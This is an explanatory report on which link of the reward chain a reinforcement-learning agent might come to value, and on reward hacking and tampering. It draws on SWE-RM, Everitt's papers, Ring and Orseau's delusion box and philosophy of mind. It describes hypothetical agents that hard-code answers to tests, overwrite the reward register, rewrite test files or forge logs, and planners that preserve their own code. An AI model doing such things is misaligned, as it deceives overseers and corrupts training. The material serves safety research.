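# What a reward-trained AI agent would value: the outcome, the test, the score or the reward signal

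## What could "success" refer to in a training run?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. A training algorithm uses this numerical score, called the reward, to adjust the agent so that highly rewarded actions become more likely. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reinforcement learning for many kinds of tasks, from fixing software to solving mathematics problems.

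A reward-trained agent may end up with goals, in the modest sense that it steers towards the same kind of result in situations its training never covered. Researchers disagree about which goals to expect. One candidate is success, because all the tasks have it in common, but the word is ambiguous. When a coding task goes well, the program works, the tests pass, a grader gives a high score and a computer stores a high number. An agent could in principle come to value any of these.

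### From an episode to an update

Suppose a company trains an agent to fix bugs. The agent receives the code of an accounting program and a user's complaint that the export button drops the last row of the table. It reads files, edits code, runs commands and submits a patch, a set of changes to the program. Test code then runs the patched program and records whether it behaves as it should. A reward model, a neural network trained to predict such judgments, processes the whole record of the agent's work and outputs a score between 0 and 1.

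*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes real training of this kind at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team. The reward model outputs YES or NO for whether the agent resolved the issue, and the mark s is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The reward is 1 + s if the patch passes the tests, s if it fails them, and s − 0.5 if the agent never finishes.

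Now let the agent attempt the accounts bug four times. Two attempts pass the tests, with marks of 0.9 and 0.5, and so earn 1.9 and 1.5. Another fails with a mark of 0.6 and earns 0.6. The last runs out of time with a mark of 0.1 and earns −0.4. The average is 0.9. In a simple version of the algorithms in use, the update compares each attempt with that average:

change in θ = η × Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ)

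Here θ stands for the parameters of the agent's neural network, η for a small step size, rᵢ for the reward of attempt i and r̄ for the average reward. π(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) is the probability the network gives to the action at step t, given everything that has happened earlier in the attempt, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make that action more probable. The update therefore pushes every action in the best attempt up with weight 1.0 and every action in the unfinished one down with weight 1.3. Within an attempt, the edit that fixed the bug gets the same weight as an idle detour on the way to it. The formula has no term for the accounts program, so whatever happened to the missing row affects the agent only through the reward.

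All the actions in an attempt share one reward, so they form an episode. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines an episode this way and notes that it need not match a transcript. If developers also train the agent to check its own patch for mistakes, and reward the check separately, the check is its own episode.

### The reward chain

The reward chain is the sequence of events between the accounts program and the update. It begins with the outcome in the world (the program exports every row). Next comes the test result, and then the score from the grader, which is whatever turns an episode into a score, whether test code, a human rater, a reward model or some mixture. The last link is the reward register, the stored number that the training algorithm uses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025)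 describes how feedback from either a person or a program ends up in some memory location on a computer, where the training procedure reads it.

Real chains are less tidy than this. Shum and colleagues trained their reward model on records of past work labelled good or bad according to test results, so its score is a prediction of those results, which are themselves a proxy for whether the program works. Graders also vary between projects. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) covers more than 50 papers and finds rewards based on running the code, on similarity to a reference solution and on learned models of human preference.

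On the distal reading, "success" means the outcome in the world, at the far end of the chain, so an agent with this goal aims to produce a program that exports every row. On the proximal reading, "success" means a link nearer the agent, such as the test result, the score or the stored number. The two readings lead to the same behavior in an ordinary episode, because the links are all favorable or all unfavorable together. The table shows four episodes in which one link is favorable and a neighboring link is unfavorable.

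| Episode | Program works | Tests pass | Score is high | Stored number is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is sound, but a test demands one exact wording of an error message | yes | no | no | no |
| The patch returns correct answers for the tested inputs and for nothing else | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The patch is wrong, but the reward model overrates it | no | no | yes | yes |
| The agent finds a software flaw and overwrites the register | no | no | no | yes |

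Faulty tests, as in the top row, are common. Shum and colleagues report that tests taken from public code repositories are often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the issue at hand. They also report that most training tasks come from automated pipelines, with tests whose quality hasn't been checked.

They also ran into the overrated patch. Two of their early reward models were about equally good at picking the best of many attempts, but one often gave inflated scores to failed attempts and low scores to successful ones, and training with it became unstable and collapsed. Their combined formula offers some protection that the reward model alone would not, since a failed attempt can earn at most 1 and a passing attempt at least 1. Training then reinforces a wrong patch only when enough of the other attempts at the same bug also do badly, which is likely on hard bugs.

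In Redwood Research's hypothetical case of the overwritten register, the tests fail and the logged reward is low, but the number that reaches the training algorithm is high.

### The invariance premise

The usual argument that an agent would value success, on any reading of the term, rather than exported rows or tidy code starts from the variety of the training tasks. This report calls it the invariance premise. A goal specific to accounts software helps with the accounts bug, so training strengthens it there, but it brings no reward when the next task is a maze or a sonnet. A goal of the form "succeed at whatever this task is" helps on all of them, so training strengthens it every time. Redwood Research gives this as one reason to expect simple, general goals, because training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances. In *Reward is not the optimization target*,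 Turner (2022) is sceptical that agents will pursue reward, but allows that a broad curriculum could reinforce reward-directed thinking across many tasks while reinforcing each task-specific structure only narrowly.

The premise has a little experimental support. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to find an object of fixed color and shape, such as a red cross, in computer-generated mazes. They then trained most of the agents in a second stage with another object. To test the agents, they put two objects in a maze and counted which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Roughly as the premise predicts, when the two training objects shared a feature, such as redness, agents valued that feature more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and they valued the second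 object's other feature much less than they would have without the overlap.

The same experiment also counts against a strong version of the premise. Values from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second objective did not include, so narrow goals do not necessarily disappear when training stops rewarding them. Redness is also visible on the screen from the start, whereas an agent would have to form a concept of success before training could strengthen a goal built on it.

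Even if we grant the premise, it favors only what all the tasks share, and they share every link of the reward chain, so it doesn't single one out. A sonnet has no unit tests, but a rater or a reward model takes their place, so there is still an outcome (a good poem), a check, a score and a stored number. Turner makes the general point about selection. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

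Bengio and colleagues imagine a clever agent that looks back over its past successes and notices that they share a cause, a high value written to a memory location. That is correct, but the agent could equally notice that the grader's score was high each time, and that it had done what the task asked nearly every time. In training, the stored value matches success without exception, because the update follows that value by construction, whereas the outcome has exceptions like those in the table. How much these exceptions matter depends on how often they occur and on which hypotheses the learner tends to favor, and the invariance premise doesn't establish either.

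### Reward as cause, evidence and goal

The word "reward" is also ambiguous, because the same stored number can play three roles. The first is to cause the update, as in the formula above. The agent doesn't need to know about the number for this to work, and in a standard run the number goes to the training algorithm and never appears in the agent's input. Turner suggests "cognition-updater" as a less misleading name for reward. In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a can. The update strengthens whatever computations led the agent to put the trash there, and those were probably about trash.

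From this, Turner concludes that agents trained by policy-gradient methods, the family the formula belongs to, will probably not make reward their primary goal. Reward indisputably causes updates, but the conclusion about goals goes further and is contested. The essay itself describes one way the conclusion could fail. If someone eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward also strengthens that thought, and the person comes to care somewhat more about reward.

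Reward can also serve as evidence about what the developers want. In the slides of a talk, de Font Reaulx contrasts this view with the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the agent both learns from reward and aims for it. In the alternative model, a hidden quantity determines what is valuable, and reward signals are observations of it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between the observed reward, which the agent receives, and the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind. An agent that treats reward as evidence uses the observed reward to learn about the intended one. If it found that a test had given it a low score for not using an arbitrary wording, it would discount that score.

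Finally, the agent's goal can be reward itself. Under Turner's behavioral criterion, an agent is a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward without task completion over task completion without reward. "Reward-seeker" usually means a model that pursues reward on the current episode for its own sake. Redwood Research argues that some agents might aim at targets beyond the stored reward value, such as being deployed.

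An agent that treats reward only as evidence fits the distal reading, while an agent whose goal is reward itself fits the proximal reading. Reward's causal role in training is compatible with both, so even an exact description of the training algorithm doesn't establish what the agent's goal is.

### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

Reward hacking is getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, without altering the grading system. The patch that works only for the tested inputs is a clear case. DeepMind (2020) calls this "specification gaming" and compares it to a student who copies another's homework and gets the marks without learning the material. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally using a true reward function and an imperfect proxy for it. Hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leads to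 poor performance on the true reward, and a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Test results do not meet this condition, because an agent that switches from genuine attempts at a fix, which sometimes fail a test, to patches that only reproduce the tested answers raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Reward tampering means changing either the machinery that produces the reward or the information fed into it. Everitt and colleagues treat these as separate problems and formally analyze when an agent would gain from tampering. A coding agent changes the machinery if it overwrites the register or rewrites the grader's test file so that every test passes. It changes the information if it gives the reward model a forged log of a successful test run. Everitt and colleagues' own example of changing the information is a self-driving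 car that exploits a flaw in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. Bengio and colleagues compare reward hacking to a corporation finding loopholes in the tax code, and reward tampering to a corporation influencing the legislation itself.

Whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designers intended. An agent that edits a test file, for example, may be tampering or may be doing the job it was assigned. Everitt and colleagues stress that tampering with the reward function cannot be identified from a description of states, actions and rewards alone, because someone must first specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and how the agent may legitimately affect it.

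Wireheading is an older and broader name for an agent taking control of its own reward signal. The image comes from experiments published by Olds and Milner in 1954, in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure center pressed a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat and sleep. People have since used the word in different ways. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) restricts it to manipulation of the measurement process and classes it as a kind of reward hacking, while the post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* lists ordinary specification gaming among the things people call wireheading. "Hacking" and "tampering" are more useful words for particular acts.

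Both words describe what an agent does, while the distal and proximal readings describe what it wants, which its behavior can fail to reveal. Redwood Research regards hard-coding the answers to faulty tests as a rote habit that need not involve any goal about reward. Conversely, an agent that cares only about the register might submit honest patches for an entire training run if they are its surest way to get a high number.

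## Why does past reward not settle which link is meant?

Even with a long record of episodes, a learner usually can't work out which link of the reward chain its reward depends on. Bayes' rule, the basic rule for revising beliefs in light of data, explains why.

### When all the links agree

Take two hypotheses about the coding tasks. On the outcome hypothesis, an episode earns a high reward when the program works. On the test hypothesis, it earns a high reward when the tests pass. After some data D, the odds between them are

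P(outcome | D) / P(test | D) = [P(outcome) / P(test)] × [P(D | outcome) / P(D | test)]

The ratio P(outcome) / P(test) is the prior odds, or how much more plausible the learner found the outcome hypothesis than the test hypothesis before it had any data. The likelihood ratio, P(D | outcome) / P(D | test), compares how probable the learner's actual rewards were under each hypothesis. Suppose that in each of 1,000 episodes the program worked exactly when the tests passed. Every reward then has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a learner that began with odds of 3 to 1 for the outcome keeps those odds. A million more such episodes would not change them. The same is true of the grader's score and the stored number, as long as they agree with the outcome and the tests.

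Policy-gradient training has the same problem, even though it does not apply Bayes' rule. Agents with either goal can behave alike and earn the same rewards as long as the links agree.

When past reward fits every hypothesis about which link is meant equally well, the agent's prior decides among them. For a neural network, the prior is its inductive bias, the tendency to favor some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. The agent could also deliberately break one link and observe the reward, since the result would be more probable under some hypotheses than others. A later section examines which links such experiments favor.

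### What an imperfect grader adds

When a grader makes a mistake, the links no longer match, even if nobody has set up an experiment to separate them. The following calculation is this report's own, not a published result. Suppose an agent has been through 1,000 episodes, and in 20 of them the tests failed a working patch or passed a broken one. These errors are random. After each episode the agent sees whether the program worked and whether the tests passed, and the reward is high exactly when the tests passed.

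The test hypothesis fits all 1,000 rewards, so it gives the record a probability of 1. The first error refutes the outcome hypothesis in its strict form, so it needs a margin: reward follows the outcome, with a 2% chance of error each time. It then gives each of the 980 ordinary rewards a probability of 0.98 and each of the 20 surprising ones a probability of 0.02:

P(D | outcome) = 0.98⁹⁸⁰ × 0.02²⁰ ≈ 2⁻¹⁴¹

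Each bit is a factor of two in probability, so the outcome hypothesis is about 141 bits behind. The entropy of a 2% error rate, −0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98, is about 0.141 bits per episode, which gives the same total over 1,000 episodes. A learner that began with even odds would end with odds of more than 10⁴² to 1 against the outcome hypothesis.

How decisive this evidence is depends on the prior. In formal models of simplicity, a hypothesis loses one bit of prior support for each extra bit in its description. The outcome hypothesis would be as probable as its rival if its description were 141 bits shorter than its rival's, which is about 18 characters of ordinary computer text. It is hard to say how such lengths compare inside a neural network. The evidence gap also grows with experience, to about 1,414 bits over 10,000 episodes, so enough episodes would outweigh any fixed prior advantage.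 The gap is much smaller with a better grader. With one error in 1,000 episodes, it is about 11 bits, or odds of roughly 2,700 to 1.

The most important assumption is that the agent sees the test results. If it sees only its patch and how the program behaves, it cannot tell which 20 verdicts were wrong, so under the test hypothesis, too, each reward has a probability of 0.98 or 0.02. Both hypotheses then fit the rewards equally badly, and the odds between them do not change. Many coding agents can run some tests themselves, but developers can keep the final tests hidden.

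The calculation also assumes that the agent always knows whether the program worked. An agent that sometimes misjudges this will usually find more disagreements between outcome and reward, which will put the outcome hypothesis further behind. The calculation also favors the outcome hypothesis by assuming some knowledge of the error rate. For a learner that began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the gap would be about 148 bits.

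The 141 bits are evidence against the outcome, but they do not change the relative probabilities of the test result, the score and the stored number, because those three matched in every episode. The calculation also concerns only what predicts reward, which need not be what the agent comes to value, as a later section discusses.

### The impossibility result for corrupted reward

A random 2% error is mild. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines what an agent can learn when the errors may take any form. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. It then adds a corruption function C_s for each state s, which turns the true reward Ṙ(s), a number between 0 and 1, into the observed reward R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)). The agent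 sees only R̂. The paper measures failure by regret, the amount of true reward an agent misses compared with an agent that knew all the facts from the start. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the maximum reading.

If the robot has to allow for every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, the worst-case regret of any strategy is at least half that of the worst strategy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, in which the true reward of every state is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function reverses the flip. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals possible in the original world.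 The highest total possible in the mirror world is then t − m. The robot's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m whatever the robot does, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m.

The robot is like the learner whose odds never change. Whether it stays in the shower or bakes cakes instead, the reward reading for that choice may be the false one. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because if every kind of corruption is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the true reward.

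Their next result assumes that corruption is rare, with as few as two corrupt states. They also make the world easy by letting the agent reach every state, stay wherever it likes and find plenty of states with high true reward. They then consider two ideal Bayesian agents. One maximizes observed reward. The other maximizes true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about it, so it has a distal goal by construction. Both do terribly in the worst case, where their average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, with n the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, that is 0.9. The agent that wants true reward fails because it cannot find out which states are corrupt. It settles on whichever observed reward looks like the best sign of high true reward, and a corrupt state may produce that observed reward. This is a worst case over a set of worlds built for the proof,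 so it doesn't tell us how often such an agent would fail in practice. It does show that an agent can want true reward and still fail to get it when its only evidence comes through the corrupted channel.

Changing what the agent can observe can resolve this ambiguity. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other reading to contradict a corrupt one. Suppose there are two states, A and B, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. An ordinary agent that reads 0 in A and 1 in B can't tell whether the true rewards are 0 and 1, both 0 (if B is corrupt) or both 1 (if A is corrupt). But if the agent receives reports about both states from each state, and both sets of reports give 0 for A and 1 for B, the reports must be correct, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

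Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled reinforcement learning and prove a general version. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can still learn the whole true reward function if, for every state, it gets reports either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states, most of which must then be right. Its average regret then falls to zero. An agent could plausibly meet this condition by learning values from stories, or from supervisors who carefully evaluate situations in the lab. An agent that learns by watching a person act may not meet it, because the person's actions mostly give information about nearby states. For the agent that fixed the accounts program, the accounts department might provide a comparable report a month later by confirming that the exported tables are complete.

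The guarantee assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a report, not on what the report is about. A short-circuited sensor fits this assumption, but a misconception shared by all the raters doesn't, because the raters would repeat it wherever the agent was.

An agent can also partly remedy the problem without extra information by choosing at random among the many states with high observed reward, instead of seeking the highest. In an easy world with at most 0.1% of states corrupt, its average regret is at most about 0.06.

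### Means and ends

A similar ambiguity can enter the reward itself when developers train a reward model on people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that a common way of learning rewards from choices can mix up these cases, and that in some environments even a slight mix-up has severe consequences.

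People consider future rewards when they choose. In the paper's model, a person compares two short sequences of events by adding up the rewards in each, plus the value of the state where it ends, meaning the further reward they expect from there. The common method for learning a reward from these comparisons leaves out the value term. If the data compare single steps from the same state, and there are enough comparisons to connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. The method therefore treats states that lead to reward as rewarding in themselves.

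Marklund and colleagues show the damage in an example with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. It then reaches an instrumental state, which has a reward of −1 and is useful only as a way to reach the goal. One more move takes it to the goal, which has a large reward M, and from there it returns to the common state. The best policy keeps cycling through the three states. The worst stays in the instrumental state forever and averages −1 per step. If the learned reward is a mixture of 1 − β parts true reward and β parts value, then however small β is, an agent that maximizes the mixture will stay in the instrumental state when M is large enough and ε small enough. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step, and a β of about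 0.13 is enough to make the agent stay in the instrumental state (this report's arithmetic again).

Something like this has happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to use a ladder to reach a key and finish a level. Marklund and colleagues point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting learned reward without ever finishing the level.

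The reward chain differs from this case because the test result comes after the working program and is a sign of it, while the ladder comes before the key and helps the player get it. The paper also studies a mistaken reward function, not the goal that an agent forms in training. But in both cases the ambiguity arises because two things always occur together in the data. The example also shows that the harm from a slightly wrong target depends on the environment as well as on the size of the error.

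### The fly and the retinal image

Philosophers of mind face a version of this problem, called the problem of distal content. When a frog sees a fly, a state occurs in its visual system and its tongue darts out. The fly causes that state only through reflected light and an image on the retina, so why would the state be about the fly and not the retinal image? *Perceiving the World Outside* (Schulte 2018) takes it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects and not light waves or retinal images, and argues that even the most sophisticated input-oriented theory has trouble explaining this.

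Correlation cannot settle whether the state represents the fly or the image, because the two occur together. Artiga and Sebastián's *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* argues that theories based on information alone pick the wrong point in the causal chain as what is represented. The theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) therefore add the idea that what a state represents depends on its function, meaning the job for which natural selection or learning favored it.

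Fred Dretske saw that function may not settle the matter either. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down along the earth's magnetic field to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. If someone lures the bacteria up to their death with a bar magnet, the magnets may have misrepresented where the sediment is, or they may have correctly represented the local magnetic field. Selection for indicating the sediment was also selection for indicating the field, because the magnets indicated the sediment by indicating the field. The same is true of reward training when the links agree, since selecting for programs that work also selects for programs that pass the tests.

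Dretske's solution applies to animals with several routes to the same object. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, gives the example of a kangaroo rat that can either see or hear a rattlesnake. The sight and the sound produce the same internal state, so that state is not about either one alone. It could still be about "this image or that sound", so Dretske adds learning. If the rat can come to recognize snakes by smell, and later by other signs, no fixed list of stimuli stays correct, and only the snake remains constant. Philosophers dispute whether this works. Garson defends it by arguing that no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to any particular finite list of stimuli.

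Training also detects a language model's success by several routes, because graders differ from task to task and developers keep adding new ones. But the rat's routes come together only inside the rat, whereas the model's come together outside it, in the reward register. Dretske's solution therefore applies only in part. It counts against a goal tied to a particular test or grader, but leaves both the outcome and the number stored in the register as candidates.

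Schulte appeals to perceptual constancy, which makes a tennis ball look the same size as it flies towards you even though its retinal image grows. The same inner state occurs with many different images but only one real size. To rule out a long list of images as the state's content, he requires the content to be the most natural of its normal causes, meaning the one least like a list. Garson calls this requirement ad hoc and thinks the appeal to constancy is a narrower form of Dretske's idea. For a trained agent, the requirement might even pick the wrong link, favoring the stored number over the outcome, because "the stored number is high" is less like a list than "the program exports every row, or the proof is valid, or the sonnet is good". The outcome can meet this requirement equally well only if the agent has a unified concept of doing what the task requires. Constancy may help explain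 how an agent could acquire that concept, but having the concept doesn't make it the agent's goal.

Ruth Millikan works out what an animal's internal state is about by looking at the part of the animal that uses it. A frog's tongue mechanism has the job of feeding the frog, and it normally succeeds only if there is food where the tongue lands. Retinal images do not feed frogs, so the state is about food. The equivalent question for a training run is what had to be present for training to strengthen the agent's habits, and the immediate answer is a high number in the register. Millikan's approach carries over quite easily, but here it supports the proximal reading, in which the agent values that number.

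Karen Neander's solution relies on an asymmetry in which the frog's visual system responds to retinal images because that is a means of responding to the object outside, not the reverse. Developers likewise reward passed tests as a means of getting working programs, so the outcome is the end in their plan. In the training mechanism, however, the outcome was the means, because a working program strengthened the agent's habits only through the test result and the number. Whether Neander's solution carries over therefore depends on whether the developers' reasons count as part of the selection history, a question that need not be settled for the biological theory.

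Schulte also objects that Neander's condition can make a state represent too distant a cause. In a thought experiment that Garson retells, an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads have evolved to hunt red insects because they need potassium. Neander's condition seems to make the toad's state represent potassium, although her own view is that perception represents surface features such as redness. Similarly, the coding agent's target could become accurate accounts or a satisfied customer rather than a working program.

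These proposals concern perception, whereas we want to know about a goal. David Papineau's theory starts from desires and holds that a desire is for the effect that led past selection to favor it. This too is ambiguous, because a desire for food leads to eating, then to the uptake of nutrients and eventually to greater fitness. Papineau picks out the immediate effect that is the desire's specific function, which excludes nutrients and fitness, though critics doubt that this removes all the ambiguity. A similar rule would favor the working program over the test result and the number, because the agent's actions produce the program first. But the rule might stop too early and pick the patch, which comes before the working program.

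A thought experiment by Paul Pietroski suggests that even a theory that settles what an inner state represents may not predict behavior. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb a hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers, and so they escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Selection favored the state only because it kept the kimu away from snorf. On Millikan's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the state represents a place free of snorf, and Millikan accepts this. Yet if someone plants a red flag among the snorf, the kimu will eagerly go to it. Similarly, suppose a theory implies that a trained agent's goal is about the stored number, because selection worked through that number. It would not follow that the agent would overwrite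 the register if it could. It might instead pursue the working program, or something as incidental as redness is in the kimu's case.

### Pointing at things in the world

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the problem into an argument about AI risk. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he claims that there is no known way to use sense data, rewards and loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) to give a system a goal about particular things in its environment. If these tools work at all, he argues, they align a system with fairly shallow functions of the data and the reward.

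The argument's premise is that many different worlds can produce the same data. Any picture a webcam shows could come from a world that is deadly for the people outside the frame. Similarly, a high reward may come from satisfied operators, or from operators the system has deceived or replaced. Feedback that depends only on the reward signal is the same in either case.

Yudkowsky does not conclude that a trained agent will want reward. Elsewhere in the list, he argues that training on an exact loss function does not produce an agent that pursues that function. He cites natural selection as evidence, since it selected for reproductive fitness but produced humans who do not pursue fitness. He also grants that human goals are at least partly about the outside world and that an AI system's goal might be too, by accident, but he claims that developers cannot bring this about on purpose. He argues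 that beliefs are easier to correct than goals because a false belief leads to wrong predictions, while a goal that earns the same reward as the intended one causes no error for training to fix.

This goes beyond what has been proved mathematically. Bayes' rule combines the data with a prior, so if a network's inductive bias reliably favored outcomes, ambiguous data would do little harm. Everitt and colleagues also proved that an agent can learn the true reward from observed signals alone if the number of corrupt states is limited. Yudkowsky has in mind a system capable enough to corrupt any signal it receives, so no such limit applies. The theorem therefore doesn't refute his argument, but it suggests that the argument is weaker for less capable systems.

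The grading-error calculation assumed random errors, but according to MIRI's list, human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best predictor of their ratings will predict the errors too. Suppose that all 20 errors occur because raters approve broken patches whenever a long explanation comes with them. An agent could then predict the errors even with the ratings hidden, and "reward follows the raters' approval" would regain its advantage. But a regular error is also easy to describe. "Reward follows the outcome, except when a broken patch has a long explanation" predicts all 1,000 rewards as well, and the exception could take far fewer than 141 bits to state. Both hypotheses would then fit perfectly, and the learner could choose between them only by its prior.

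## When does a reward-maximizing agent gain by tampering?

Some agents have a goal that a designer wrote down. A planner is a program that predicts the results of each available course of action and takes the one that does best on a stated formula. Because we know the formula, we can calculate whether tampering would raise the planner's total instead of guessing at the inductive bias of a neural network. Much of the work on this question concerns idealized planners, which know their situation well or have unlimited computing power.

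### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and an agent's senses. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and gives the box a small program d. The box runs d on the observation oᵉ that the world sends back, and the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged. The box stands for any means by which an agent could alter its own inputs, such as rewiring the hardware that delivers its reward.

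They compare four planners that differ mainly in what they maximize. All four are variants of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable world consistent with its experience and gives simpler worlds more weight.

The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Only doubt about whether the box exists can hold it back. Let p be the probability it gives to the box being real, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box is real and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than p per step. Leaving it alone is worth less than p × r̄ + (1 − p), because honest work never earns more than 1 even in a world with no box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

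p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an honest reward of 0.5 needs to be at most two-thirds sure of the box to switch to tampering, and one that expects 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure. A higher honest reward raises the confidence the agent needs, but if that reward is below the maximum, the agent will still switch at some level of confidence.

The goal-seeking agent has a goal instead of a reward, and each step of delay halves the value of reaching it. This agent also uses the box, because Ring and Orseau define its goal as a condition on its observations. If three suitable observations would satisfy the condition and the real route takes ten steps, the agent will use the box once p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, which is less than 1%. So replacing the reward with a goal doesn't by itself give the agent a distal goal.

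The prediction-seeking agent earns a point for each input it predicts correctly, so it uses the box to make its inputs perfectly predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, has no lasting use for the box, because it learns almost nothing from the output of a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI system, but such an agent has no particular reason to do the tasks people give it, such as fixing an accounts program.

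An agent that uses the delusion box may still act to protect itself. Ring and Orseau also let the environment overwrite the agent's code. In their simple case, the agent either keeps its code or becomes a "simpleton" that gets a reward of 0 at every step. An intact reinforcement-learning agent can use the box to get a reward of 1 at every step, so its best policy is exactly the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. It can also stay alert, because it has to falsify only the reward and can leave its other observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating before it uses the box.

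Ring and Orseau argue for most of this informally, with proofs where they could. The central idea was not entirely new. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

### Causal influence diagrams

Ring and Orseau needed a separate argument for each agent. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues use a general method that starts with a causal influence diagram.

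The diagram shows variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. A circle is an event, a square is a decision, and a diamond is a utility, a quantity the agent tries to maximize. If there are several utilities, the agent maximizes their sum. An arrow into a circle or diamond means that the variable at the arrow's start affects the one at its tip. A dotted arrow into a square means that the agent knows the value of the variable at the arrow's start when it makes the decision.

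In a diagram of the accounts bug, the square would be the agent's choice of patch. An arrow runs from the square to a circle for whether the program works, another from that circle to one for whether the tests pass, and a third from there to the utility, which is the reward. If the agent can also edit the test file, an additional arrow runs directly from the square to the circle for the tests.

Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams to identify possible instrumental goals, which are things an agent would try to bring about for the sake of its utility. An agent can affect only variables downstream of its decisions, and it has a reason to affect them only if they are upstream of a utility. An instrumental goal must therefore lie on a directed path from a decision to a utility. In the coding diagram, the test result lies on two such paths. The developers want the agent to use the path through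 the working program, while the path that bypasses the program represents tampering.

If every path from a variable to a utility runs through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent may want to affect the variable only to get better information, as when it repairs a broken log so that it can read the error messages. When a piece of information can't improve the decision, the analyst can delete the dotted arrow that carries it, which may remove a path.

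The test is reliable only for ruling goals out. If the diagram has no path, the agent has no such goal, but even if there is a path, the agent may have nothing to gain. For example, an agent gains nothing by changing a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward. The test also depends on the diagram being correct. An engineer who forgot that the agent could edit the test file would leave out an arrow and wrongly conclude that the file was safe from tampering.

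### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a small game. An agent moves around a grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. At each step t, the reward is

Rₜ = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The two parameters start at +1 and −1, which reflects what the user wants. But each parameter has its own square on the grid, and the parameter changes sign when the agent steps on that square. These squares represent the fact that the program that computes a real robot's reward runs on a computer within the robot's world.

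Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the agent can move them all into the goal area. If it delivers only the diamond, it earns a reward of 1 per step. If it first steps on the rock square, so that Θ_rock becomes +1, and then delivers everything, it earns 1 + 2 = 3 per step. That result is worth 1 − 2 = −1 by the user's original standard.

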